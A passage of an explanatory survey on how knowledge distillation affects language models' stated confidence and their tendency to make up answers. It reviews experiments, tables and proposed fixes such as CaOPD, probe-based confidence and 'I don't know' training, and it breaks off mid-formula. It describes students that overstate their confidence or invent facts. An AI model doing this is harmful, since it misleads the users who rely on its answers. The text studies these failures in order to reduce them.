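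A student weaker than its teacher can have calibrated token probabilities and still overstate its confidence. In the example above, "90%" follows every answer, so the student can predict those tokens perfectly even though the number is 30 points too high.

A teacher's stated confidence usually varies from question to question. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the teacher is right 98% of the time on the easy ones and 82% on the hard ones, and states those figures as its confidence. If the student copies these figures but is right only 85% and 35% of the time, it is overconfident by 13 and 47 points, or 30 on average. Its confidence is still higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones. A developer who measured the student's accuracy could convert 98% to 85% and 82% to 35%, at least for questions of the same kind.

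### A teacher with extra information

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied this problem in on-policy distillation. The team, at Salesforce, used self-distillation, in which one model plays both roles. As the student, the model gets only a question $x$. As the teacher, it also gets some extra context $z$, such as an expert's demonstration, a correct solution or feedback from an automatic checker. The student writes a response $y$, made up of its reasoning, its answer and a statement of confidence. The loss compares the two sets of probabilities at every token:

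$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|y_{<t},x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|y_{<t},x,z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The sum includes the tokens of the confidence statement. A teacher with the correct answer in its prompt puts most of its probability for those tokens on values near 100%, so the loss pushes the student towards those values too, even though the student's prompt doesn't contain the answer.

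Zhang and colleagues support this account with three propositions. The first is that the student can't reproduce the teacher's chance of success from the question alone, because that chance depends on which hint the teacher received. For example, suppose the student answers a question correctly 60% of the time, half of the possible hints raise the teacher's chance of success to 90%, and the other half are misleading and lower it to 30%. The student's best single estimate of the teacher's chance, measured by squared error, is the average of 60%, which is also the student's own success rate.

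The second proposition concerns entropy. On average, the teacher's responses are less spread out with the hint than without it, by exactly the amount of information the hint carries about the response:

$$H(A|X) = H(A|X,Z) + I(A;Z|X)$$

A student that matches the narrower distribution becomes more certain without having the information that justified the certainty. The equation covers only the teacher. The proof does not establish that a more certain student will write a higher confidence number. That claim rests on an argument about how training behaves.

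The third proposition is about which hints developers choose. They use demonstrations and successful attempts as hints, so in practice every hint might raise the teacher's chance of success to 90%. The teacher's average chance would then no longer equal the student's, and the student's confidence target would be 30 points too high.

All three propositions compare the teacher with the student at a single moment. Distillation also makes the student more accurate, and none of the propositions limits the size of that gain. So only measurement can show whether the student ends up more overconfident than it was before distillation.

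### Confidence rose but the gap shrank

Zhang and colleagues ran two self-distillation methods on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using science questions and a tool-use task. SDFT gives the teacher demonstrations prepared in advance, while SDPO gives it the model's own successful attempts. The table shows the average stated confidence in percent and, in brackets, how many points it exceeds accuracy.

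| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 (58.7) | 97.2 (48.1) | 93.5 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 (32.4) | 99.6 (32.0) | 97.3 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1 (49.3) | 88.2 (43.0) | 94.9 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 (36.7) | 98.1 (30.5) | 98.5 (30.5) |

In all eight of the researchers' comparisons, on-policy distillation raised confidence but narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, because accuracy rose by more. These results don't support their conclusion that on-policy distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and lowered its ECE from 0.587 to 0.486. SDPO raised accuracy to 80.6% and lowered ECE to 0.157.

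The gap between confidence and accuracy also had little room to widen in this experiment. Qwen3-8B started at 89.7% confidence on science questions, so its confidence could rise by at most 10.3 points, while SDFT raised its accuracy by 18.1 points. The result might differ for a model that starts with lower confidence.

There is a better case that distillation made stated confidence less useful. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B's confidence on tool use averaged 99.6%, while its accuracy was 67.6%. Even if it had been fully confident in every correct answer, its wrong answers would have averaged about 98.8%, so a user could no longer spot errors by their lower confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that a correct response has strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one, which fell from 0.396 to 0.085. But with SDFT this probability fell in only one of the other three comparisons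 and rose in two, and with SDPO it rose in all four.

These experiments also don't test a large teacher with a small student. A larger teacher's success rate without hints depends only on the question, so the first proposition doesn't apply and the student could in principle learn that rate. But it would be learning the teacher's rate instead of its own, like the student that writes "90%" and is right 60% of the time. It remains unclear how far the student's own gains in accuracy would close that gap.

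### Using the student's measured success rate

The repair that Zhang and colleagues propose, called CaOPD, changes the confidence target and leaves the rest of the loss alone. For each question, the student writes $K$ responses without any hint, and a checker marks each one right or wrong:

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x,a_k)$$

$R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, so if five of the student's eight responses are correct, $\hat\mu$ is 62.5%. The method replaces the confidence stated in both the student's response and the teacher's hint with this figure, then trains with the same divergence as before. The student still imitates the teacher's reasoning, but it learns to state a confidence based on its own accuracy.

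The repair barely changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the science questions, which went from 49.1% to 50.0% with SDFT and from 80.6% to 80.3% with SDPO. It improved calibration more with SDFT, where ECE fell from 0.486 to 0.266, than with SDPO, where ECE fell from 0.157 to 0.141. But the repair overcorrected with SDFT, lowering the model's average confidence to 38.2%, almost 12 points below its accuracy.

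The researchers highlight that, on tool use with SDFT, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 32.0 points to −0.7. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.228. The average gap was small because overconfidence on some answers cancelled out underconfidence on others.

The repaired SDPO compares more favourably with reinforcement learning. RLCR, which adds a penalty for miscalibration to the reward, gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.143 on science questions, about the same as the repaired SDPO, but was less accurate, at 65.8%. On Olmo, RLCR was slightly better calibrated than the repaired SDPO (an ECE of 0.229 against 0.241) but again less accurate (53.4% against 64.0%).

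The repair needs several attempts per question, since a single attempt can only give 0% or 100%. Zhang and colleagues found that eight were enough. The repair works most naturally where a program can check the answers. Its benefits partly carried over to a different subject. A Qwen3-8B trained on tool use and tested on chemistry had an ECE of 0.599 without the repair and 0.358 with it, which is still poor.

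### Taking the number from a probe

The confidence target can also come from the model's internal activations. Brown and Russell used a probe on a teacher's activations to give a small student better answer probabilities. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to the numerical confidence that a reasoning model states.

They fitted a linear probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probe reads the model's activations between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. On Qwen3-14B it was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, even on sets of factual questions it had not been fitted to:

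| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

To put the probe's estimate into the text, Xi and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question from the reasoning model and replaced every confidence figure in them with the probe's score. In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the UK's European City of Culture in 1990 (it was Glasgow) and gave 85% confidence. The probe's score was 66%, so 66% replaced the original figure in both the reasoning and the final line. A second language model rated whether the wording still fitted the number, because "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35% would be a confusing training example. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of the same model on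 the responses that passed.

The new model's ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA, down from 0.178, and averaged 0.113 on the other three sets, down from 0.542. A variant that gives all 20 responses to a question their average score did slightly better on those three sets, at 0.099. Without the replacement step, the student stayed nearly as miscalibrated as the model that wrote its training text. This is fairly direct evidence that students pick up stated confidence, including its errors, from the teacher's text.

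Xi and colleagues also tried labelling responses with the model's measured accuracy on each question, which is close to what the Salesforce repair, CaOPD, does. These labels estimated accuracy better than the probe did but produced a less well-calibrated student. Xi and colleagues attribute this to variation in measured accuracy between questions that the model's activations don't reflect, which the student can only memorise. The two results don't directly conflict, because CaOPD recomputes the success rate from the student as it trains and was tested on science and tool use rather than on recall of facts.

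Given one right and one wrong response to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It mostly detects which questions the model can answer. On a set of mathematics problems, its scores were still useful for ranking responses but were no longer calibrated as probabilities.

The teacher and student in this study were the same size and from the same family, so a score that described the teacher was nearly right for the student. Training a much smaller model on text containing a 14-billion-parameter model's probe scores would presumably bring back the original problem.

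### Reliability judgements from a stronger teacher

The method in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary distillation because it uses a stronger teacher. The model labels each step of its reasoning, for example as "reliable" or "unreliable", instead of giving one confidence score at the end. It then bases its final answer on the reliable steps.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model writes its usual reasoning, and an automatic pipeline splits each step into claims and checks them against search results. The share of supported claims determines the step's label. GPT-5 then revises the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result. In the second stage, the model writes new labelled responses and learns from a stronger teacher's token probabilities on them.

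This arrangement avoids part of the problem with copied confidence because the first stage labels the student's own claims, and in the second stage the teacher judges text the student wrote. A claim's truth doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so the teacher can judge a student's claim correctly even when the teacher would have done better itself.

The researchers scored the models on five tests of long factual answers, using a measure that combines the share of claims supported by evidence with the number of supported claims. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 60.60 to 63.23 after the first stage and 66.10 after the second. Qwen3-8B's rose from 65.63 to 69.11 and then 70.63. Methods that taught the models to abstain scored far lower, at 37.87 for the 4B model, because answers that contain little information score low on this measure.

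On-policy distillation covers all the tokens, though, including the reasoning and the final answer, so some of the second-stage gain may come from general skill that the teacher passed on. A run that distils from the same teacher without the labels would separate that skill from the labels' effect, but the main results don't include one. They also cover only the finished answers, so they don't show how often a step labelled "reliable" was correct.

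### Agents and the calibration-transfer gap

Mismatched confidence could matter more for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Small differences in accuracy per step compound over the task. If errors are independent, a teacher that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time, while a student that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 36% of the time. These figures are rough because real errors are often correlated.

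Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey built on a core set of 120 papers, give this mismatch a definition. Let $\hat R(h_t)$ be an estimate of the chance that a task will succeed, given the history $h_t$ of what has happened up to step $t$, and suppose it is calibrated for the teacher $\pi_T$. The calibration-transfer gap is the estimate's worst error when the student $\pi_S$ generates the histories:

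$$\Delta(\pi_S) = \sup_c \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_S}\big[Y \,\big|\, \hat R(h_t)=c\big] - c\,\Big|$$

$Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\tau$ is the whole sequence of steps. This formula takes the largest error at any confidence level $c$, whereas ECE averages the error over levels. The teacher's gap is assumed to be zero.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons for the gap to grow in agents. The student's small deviations from the teacher accumulate, so it ends up in situations that the teacher rarely met and where nobody calibrated the confidence estimate. The student is also less capable, so it may fail in situations from which the teacher would have recovered. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own histories and might help with the first problem, but the survey found no work that tests whether it reduces the gap. The survey also found no paper in its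 collection that measures whether predictions of success on a whole task are calibrated on histories the student itself generates.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better or worse?

The R1-distilled models learned from reasoning text, and two studies seem to disagree about the effect of long reasoning on stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models are typically overconfident and become more so when they reason for longer.

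Only one of the six models in the first study, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was distilled from R1. Yoon and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and edited its reasoning to see which parts mattered. Both question sets test factual recall, where reasoning does little to improve accuracy.

| Model and reasoning | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.297 |
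| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, full reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| Without any reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.359 |

The distilled model was much better calibrated than its counterpart at about the same accuracy, but slightly worse calibrated when its reasoning was removed. The benefit seems to come from the text the model writes before giving a number, in which it raises other possible answers and sometimes rejects them. This fits the account of copied confidence, since DeepSeek trained its students on solutions to problems and not on confidence figures. Most likely the student had no teacher's figure to copy and had to derive a number from its own reasoning.

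Several things limit what this shows about distillation. The study used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B as the starting model, but the proper one is the base version, which was trained differently. The distilled model also rarely assessed its own confidence unprompted, so the researchers inserted a sentence to make it do so. Even then, it seldom stated a confidence below 55%. The study's tables also give identical results in every column for two other models, QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3. One set is probably a copy of the other, so the count of 33 out of 36 may include one model twice.

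Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, but none of DeepSeek-R1's students. The four models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. They were reasonably well calibrated on older, easier benchmarks and poorly calibrated on harder ones such as GPQA and SimpleQA. The study can't show that reasoning training made calibration worse, because it has no matched non-reasoning models. Its only non-reasoning comparison is a figure for an early version of GPT-4, taken from another report.

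A reasoning model can be overconfident and still be less overconfident than a similar model that doesn't reason, which resolves much of the dispute. The remaining overconfidence can be large, as in the probe experiments, where Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.661 on SimpleQA.

The two studies differ on the effect of longer reasoning. Yoon and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short at various points and found that calibration improved steadily as they included more of it. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose.

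They also looked at questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, where ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals average confidence, and longer reasoning made the models more confident in answers that stayed wrong. This is compatible with the first study, in which forcing a model to continue after it had finished reasoning didn't reliably help either. Reasoning seems to improve stated confidence while it is still turning up relevant doubts or better answers.

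Models may get some of this benefit without distillation. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning into the prompts of ordinary chat models. On TriviaQA, this lowered ECE from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4-32B, without further training. Reasoning models' advantage over their counterparts also grew with model size, so the smaller R1-distilled students probably gain less than the 32-billion-parameter one.

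## Students taught answers they do not know

Copying a teacher's facts raises much the same problem as copying its confidence figures. When a teacher is asked which county a small town is in, it can draw on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text. A smaller student may have learned nothing about the town, but distillation still rewards it for giving the same answer in the same confident tone. Over thousands of questions, this could teach the student to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts.

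### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. Suppose the fine-tuning data asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to report facts from the graph. If the data asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to supply a title that isn't there. Both answers in the data are correct, so checking the data for errors would not find the problem.

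Schulman expected the same thing to happen when one model writes the training data for another. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's outputs would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

Goldberg (2023) explained the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* in the same month. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalise from it, as developers hope it will from every example, and learn to make things up. Goldberg also describes the opposite error, in which the teacher doesn't know an answer that the student does, and the student learns to decline questions it could have answered. Leo Gao had argued in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that a model imitating someone with more information learns to guess the missing information and then act as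 if it had seen it.

Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", which seems too strong. The argument shows that training can push a model towards making things up, but how much a model memorises and how much it generalises has to be found by experiment.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a teacher correctly answers 100 training questions, each asking which country a town is in. Before distillation, the student answers 40 of them correctly. For each of the other 60, it can only narrow the choice to ten countries.

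On the 40 known questions, training does what the developer wants. The student learns to respond to a question with the answer it already has. On the other 60, let $a$ be the probability that the student gives to "I don't know", and suppose it splits the rest evenly between the ten countries. The answer-only loss on each question is

$$L(a) = -\log\frac{1-a}{10} = \log 10 - \log(1-a)$$

Let $a$ be the probability the student gives to "I don't know". The loss is 2.30 when $a$ is zero, 3.00 when $a$ is 0.5 and 4.61 when $a$ is 0.9. "I don't know" never appears in the teacher's text, so raising $a$ only takes probability away from the answers that do appear, and training pushes $a$ to zero.

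If the trained student is then asked 100 new questions of the same kind and again knows 40 of the answers, it will get those right and guess on the other 60. About 6 of the guesses will be correct, for a total of about 46 right and 54 wrong. A student that declined to answer the 60 would have 40 right and none wrong. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the student that guesses higher.

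The guesser's token probabilities may still be perfectly calibrated, since it gives each guess a probability of 10% and is right 10% of the time. But a user who sees only the text can't tell a guess from a known fact, because the student names a country the same way in both cases. With enough passes over the data, the student could also memorise the 60 answers. Its probability for each would then approach 100%, and it might give similarly high probabilities to its guesses on new questions.

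Training the student on the teacher's full distribution would not solve this, because a teacher that is 99% sure of the country gives the student almost the same target as the country's name alone would.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested imitation on a larger scale in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses, using 300,000 to 150 million tokens. The main dataset combined conversations users had shared online, a published set of ChatGPT answers, and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

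About 70 crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their starting models, and sometimes did worse, even with more imitation data. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model were both asked to explain how one family of reinforcement-learning algorithms improves on another. Both answers had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly right and the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

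The researchers also trained models on 6,000 synthetic examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. The models improved a great deal on the benchmark and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Six thousand examples can't contain many of the facts the benchmark tests, so the models probably learned to make better use of facts they already had. Training on a stronger teacher's answers can therefore improve a student's factual accuracy, even if the student didn't know some of those answers.

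The study supports Schulman's prediction only indirectly, because Gudibande and colleagues measured accuracy and not how often the models answered questions they should have declined. A model can copy ChatGPT's style without becoming more likely to make things up.

### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

A more direct test needs to control which training examples the model knows. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B. They proposed that a model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar examples reduces its loss by learning one "blind guess" for all of them:

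$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training target for example $i$. The guess does not depend on the question. For the town questions, it would reflect how often each country appears among the 60 answers the student doesn't know.

Kang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions. They trained one model on data where the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on data where those answers were always B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even split over the four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C. A model's answers to unfamiliar questions therefore depend on the unfamiliar examples in its training.

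In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied whether teaching a model new facts also damages its knowledge of old ones. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?", posing each one 170 times across ten different prompts. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

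The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance on held-out questions, which came after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, they had done a lot. A regression over all the runs gave

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

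where $N$ counts the training examples that the model had learned to answer and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half costs about 4.2 points. The same trend appeared on types of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

The harm is clearest in the runs that used only one kind of fact. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes.

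| Facts in the training data | All test questions | Questions the model reliably knew |
|---|---|---|
| Always right before training | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model failed on almost half of the questions that it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument is about a model that answers questions when it doesn't know the answers, but this model gave wrong answers to questions it had known how to answer. Forgetting may be the worse effect, but it needs long training. DeepSeek made only two or three passes over its data when it trained the R1-distilled models, so the result doesn't show that those students lost facts in this way. The result also comes from one model and short answers,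 and the training answers came from a database, which is a reasonable stand-in for a teacher that is always right but not for one that makes mistakes.

Later work has mostly built on these findings. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta used the same insight when it fine-tuned Llama 3, keeping the examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning on questions a model can probably already answer improves accuracy and preserves earlier knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that may explain the damage. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

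### Students trained on a teacher's translations

None of these experiments compares a distilled student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Dankers and Raunak (2025) made that comparison for translation in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. For each of five language pairs, they trained a large model on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs and had it retranslate all the source sentences. They then trained a smaller student on those translations, which is answer-only distillation, and a baseline model of the student's size on the original translations.

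The students translated better than the baselines but worse than the teachers. They also hallucinated more than the baselines. The researchers counted translations that got stuck repeating the same two words at least ten times. For example, one student translated a sentence about publishing revelations as "Die Heiligen sind in der Regel in der Regel in der Regel" ("The saints are as a rule as a rule as a rule"). The table gives the number of these repetitive translations per 10,000.

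| Language pair | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| German to English | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Polish to English | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| English to Polish | 1.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| French to German | 1.8 | 7.3 | 4.5 |

On average, the students' rate was 31% higher than the baselines', but the difference varied a lot and reversed for Polish to English. These failures are very rare. A more common failure, in which a model gives the same translation for at least five different sentences, affected 0.65% of the English-to-German student's translations and 0.56% of the baseline's. The students had more of these than the baselines in all five language pairs, by 14% on average, but no more than their teachers did.

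The students also memorised more than the baselines. Dankers and Raunak looked for sentences where a model produces the whole stored translation when given at most three quarters of the source. Among the sentences that the models reproduced exactly, this was 57% more common in students than in baselines, although the teachers had passed on only about 18% of the original translations word for word. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", completed the country's name and added the name of a website, "AmarillasLatinas.net". The teacher did not do this when given the same fragment.

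This is good evidence that answer-only distillation can increase hallucination, because the student and the baseline differ only in their training text. It is weaker evidence for the knowledge gap, because translation depends less on stored facts and a larger student that translated better than its own teacher also hallucinated more. The teacher's decoding method also mattered. The main experiments used greedy decoding. When the teacher instead compared several candidate translations, the students repeated phrases less often, and in some runs less often than the baseline.

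The researchers also fine-tuned the teacher for just 200 steps on 500,000 sentence pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly. Its students then produced 59% fewer repetitive translations, with almost no change in quality. Fine-tuning on random sentence pairs did not help.

### The traps and the adjusted teacher

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines why distillation fails in current language models, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 student and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. It identifies five traps, two of which concern comparing teacher and student probabilities at every token. Tiny disagreements about common words such as "the" can obscure the disagreements that matter. The useful signal is also sparse in mathematics, where teacher and student agree on most tokens, but dense in open-ended writing.

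Two more traps arise when the loss compares the probabilities of whole responses. Such a loss ignores the probabilities that the teacher gives to words the student didn't choose, and it becomes numerically unstable if the teacher wrote the responses. The last trap is that teachers make mistakes. The researchers had students write several responses to each question and checked whether the teacher gave a higher relative probability to a response with a wrong answer than to one with a right answer. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher did so for 47.6% of the questions.

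Zhan and colleagues regard the gap between teacher and student as the most fundamental problem, because a teacher that isn't familiar with the way a student reasons gives it poor guidance under any loss. Their solution is to fine-tune the teacher by reinforcement learning before distillation. The reward is

$$R_{\text{task}} - \beta\,D(\pi_\theta \| \pi_T) + \eta\,D(\pi_\theta \| \pi_C)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the adjusted teacher, $\pi_T$ the original teacher and $\pi_C$ a small model that stands in for the student. The first term rewards right answers and the second keeps the teacher close to its original self. With $\eta = -1$, the third term also draws the teacher towards the small model. With $\eta = +1$, it pushes the teacher away, which produces a teacher that still answers well but that others can't usefully copy. The researchers call this adjustment "calibration", but it has nothing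 to do with matching confidence to accuracy.

The table gives the students' accuracy in percent. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions.

| Student and test | Before distillation | Original teacher | Teacher drawn closer | Teacher pushed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, hard mathematics | 21.6 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 34.4 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SuperGPQA | 17.5 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 10.7 |
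| Qwen3-1.7B, hard mathematics | 27.0 | 25.9 | 37.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 29.7 | 45.7 | 54.6 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SuperGPQA | 13.5 | 19.7 | 26.9 | 5.4 |

All of these students learned by on-policy distillation. The adjusted teacher gave the Qwen student large gains and the Gemma student small ones. Some of the gain may come from a better teacher rather than a closer one, since the task reward also raised the teachers' own scores. The Gemma teacher's score on MMLU-Pro, for example, rose from 52.8% to 63.1%. But the adjusted teachers also preferred wrong responses less often, and the Qwen teacher's rate on MMLU-Pro fell from 47.6% to 36.6%.

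The link to hallucination is much less certain. Zhan and colleagues studied the failures of students whose teachers they had deliberately pushed away, and found fluent but false answers, mostly to knowledge questions. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning rewards the teacher for guessing, that the student copies this overconfidence, and that a student can't make up for missing facts by reasoning for longer.

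As a sign of such guessing, they point to a large gap between how often at least one of 16 attempts is right and how often the majority answer is right. But on MMLU-Pro, this gap was 41.5 points for the Qwen student before distillation and 29.9 points afterwards. The gap shrank as the student got worse, so it is not good evidence that distillation caused the guessing. The experiments show that a closer teacher can raise accuracy, but they don't measure abstention or ECE, so they don't show that it reduces overconfident hallucination.

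### Teaching the student to abstain

The most direct remedy is to find out which questions the student can't answer and change the training answers for those questions to "I don't know". In the example with 100 questions, the developer would keep the teacher's answers to the 40 the student knows and replace the other 60.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model. With the original answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data, so the replacements seem to have prevented the damage from long training.

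The "I don't know" answers have to go on questions that are unfamiliar to the student. Kang and colleagues trained one model with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions and another with the same number of these answers assigned at random. The first model declined more often as questions became less familiar, while the second declined at about the same rate regardless of familiarity. A teacher's refusals could cause a similar problem in distillation, because they depend on the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's.

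This answers Goldberg's main objection to supervised training, that developers don't know what a model knows. They can estimate it by asking the model repeatedly, but this takes a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model calls for their dataset. Estimating is also harder for long answers, because a model may know some of the facts and not others.

### Choosing a nearer teacher

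A teacher closer to the student in size should know fewer facts that the student lacks. Suppose the student knows 40 of 100 answers, and the teacher knows those 40 and 15 more. The teacher then gives the student 15 correct answers that the student doesn't know, instead of the 60 it would get from a teacher that knew all 100. But if the teacher guesses on the remaining 45, the student still learns to answer every question, and many of the answers it copies are wrong. A teacher closer in size therefore helps only if it also declines to answer when it doesn't know.

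The evidence on teacher size is mixed. Zhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 teachers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters for the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. On SuperGPQA, the share of questions on which the teacher preferred a wrong response rose with teacher size, from 59.7% to 61.5% to 65.6%. On CommonsenseQA it fell, from 36.7% to 33.6% to 31.9%. These figures describe the guidance the teachers would give, not the performance of students trained on it. The large gains with the adjusted Qwen teacher suggest that similarity between teacher and student matters more than size, since the researchers changed how the teacher writes without making it smaller.

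### Using the student's own answers

Training a student on its own answers is less likely to expose it to facts it has never seen. Gekhman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on text written either by a pretrained model or by a version of it that could look things up. The text with looked-up facts made the model less factual, presumably because it contained more information that was new to the model.

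On-policy distillation also uses the student's own text, but it doesn't remove the knowledge gap. If the student writes "Benedict is in", the teacher's probabilities for the next word still favour the answer the teacher knows, and training pushes the student towards it. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments with the original teachers, on-policy distillation did not consistently lead to higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning on knowledge questions. The Gemma student scored 39.2% on MMLU-Pro after on-policy distillation and 36.3% after fine-tuning, but 16.8% and 17.8% respectively on SuperGPQA.

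Goldberg recommends reinforcement learning instead, in which the student writes its own answer and a separate model compares it with a reference answer. The result depends on how the reward treats abstention. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a student with a probability $p$ of being right expects

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

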